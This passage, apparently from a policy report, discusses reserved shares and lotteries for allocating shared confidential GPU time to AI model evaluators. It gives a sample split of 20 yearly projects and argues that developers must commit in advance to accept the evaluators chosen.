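**Reserved shares** protect groups that might lose an open competition. Astronomers at Chilean institutions receive 10% of the time on major international telescopes in Chile, in return for the country hosting them. Half the time on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland goes to the EuroHPC programme, and half to the countries that helped pay for it, including Estonia and Iceland. Small countries could pool their money for a confidential server on similar terms, each with a guaranteed number of weeks, so that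 none would have to fill a whole server alone.

**Lotteries** are rarer, and the clearest examples come from research funders rather than facilities. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the British Academy have both drawn lots among applications that met a quality standard. A lottery gives newcomers the same chance as established groups and spares reviewers from ranking nearly equal proposals. It is a poor way to assign urgent work, and a developer might object to admitting an evaluator by chance, so the quality check would have to cover security as well as research.

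The shared server costed earlier had room for 20 two-week projects a year. The operator could, for example, assign ten by peer review, keep four for urgent tests, draw four by lot among qualified newcomers and reserve two for replications. The four urgent places would take up eight weeks on the only server, and if no developer offers a model at the right moment, the operator would have to fill them at short notice or leave the GPUs idle.

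A committee that allocates GPU time to evaluators can't make a developer supply its model. Developers would have to promise in advance to accept whichever evaluators the committee chose, and to object only on agreed grounds, such as a failed security check or a job with a competitor. Without that promise, a developer could reject any evaluator it disliked, even one chosen by a fair lottery, and would still control who tests its models.
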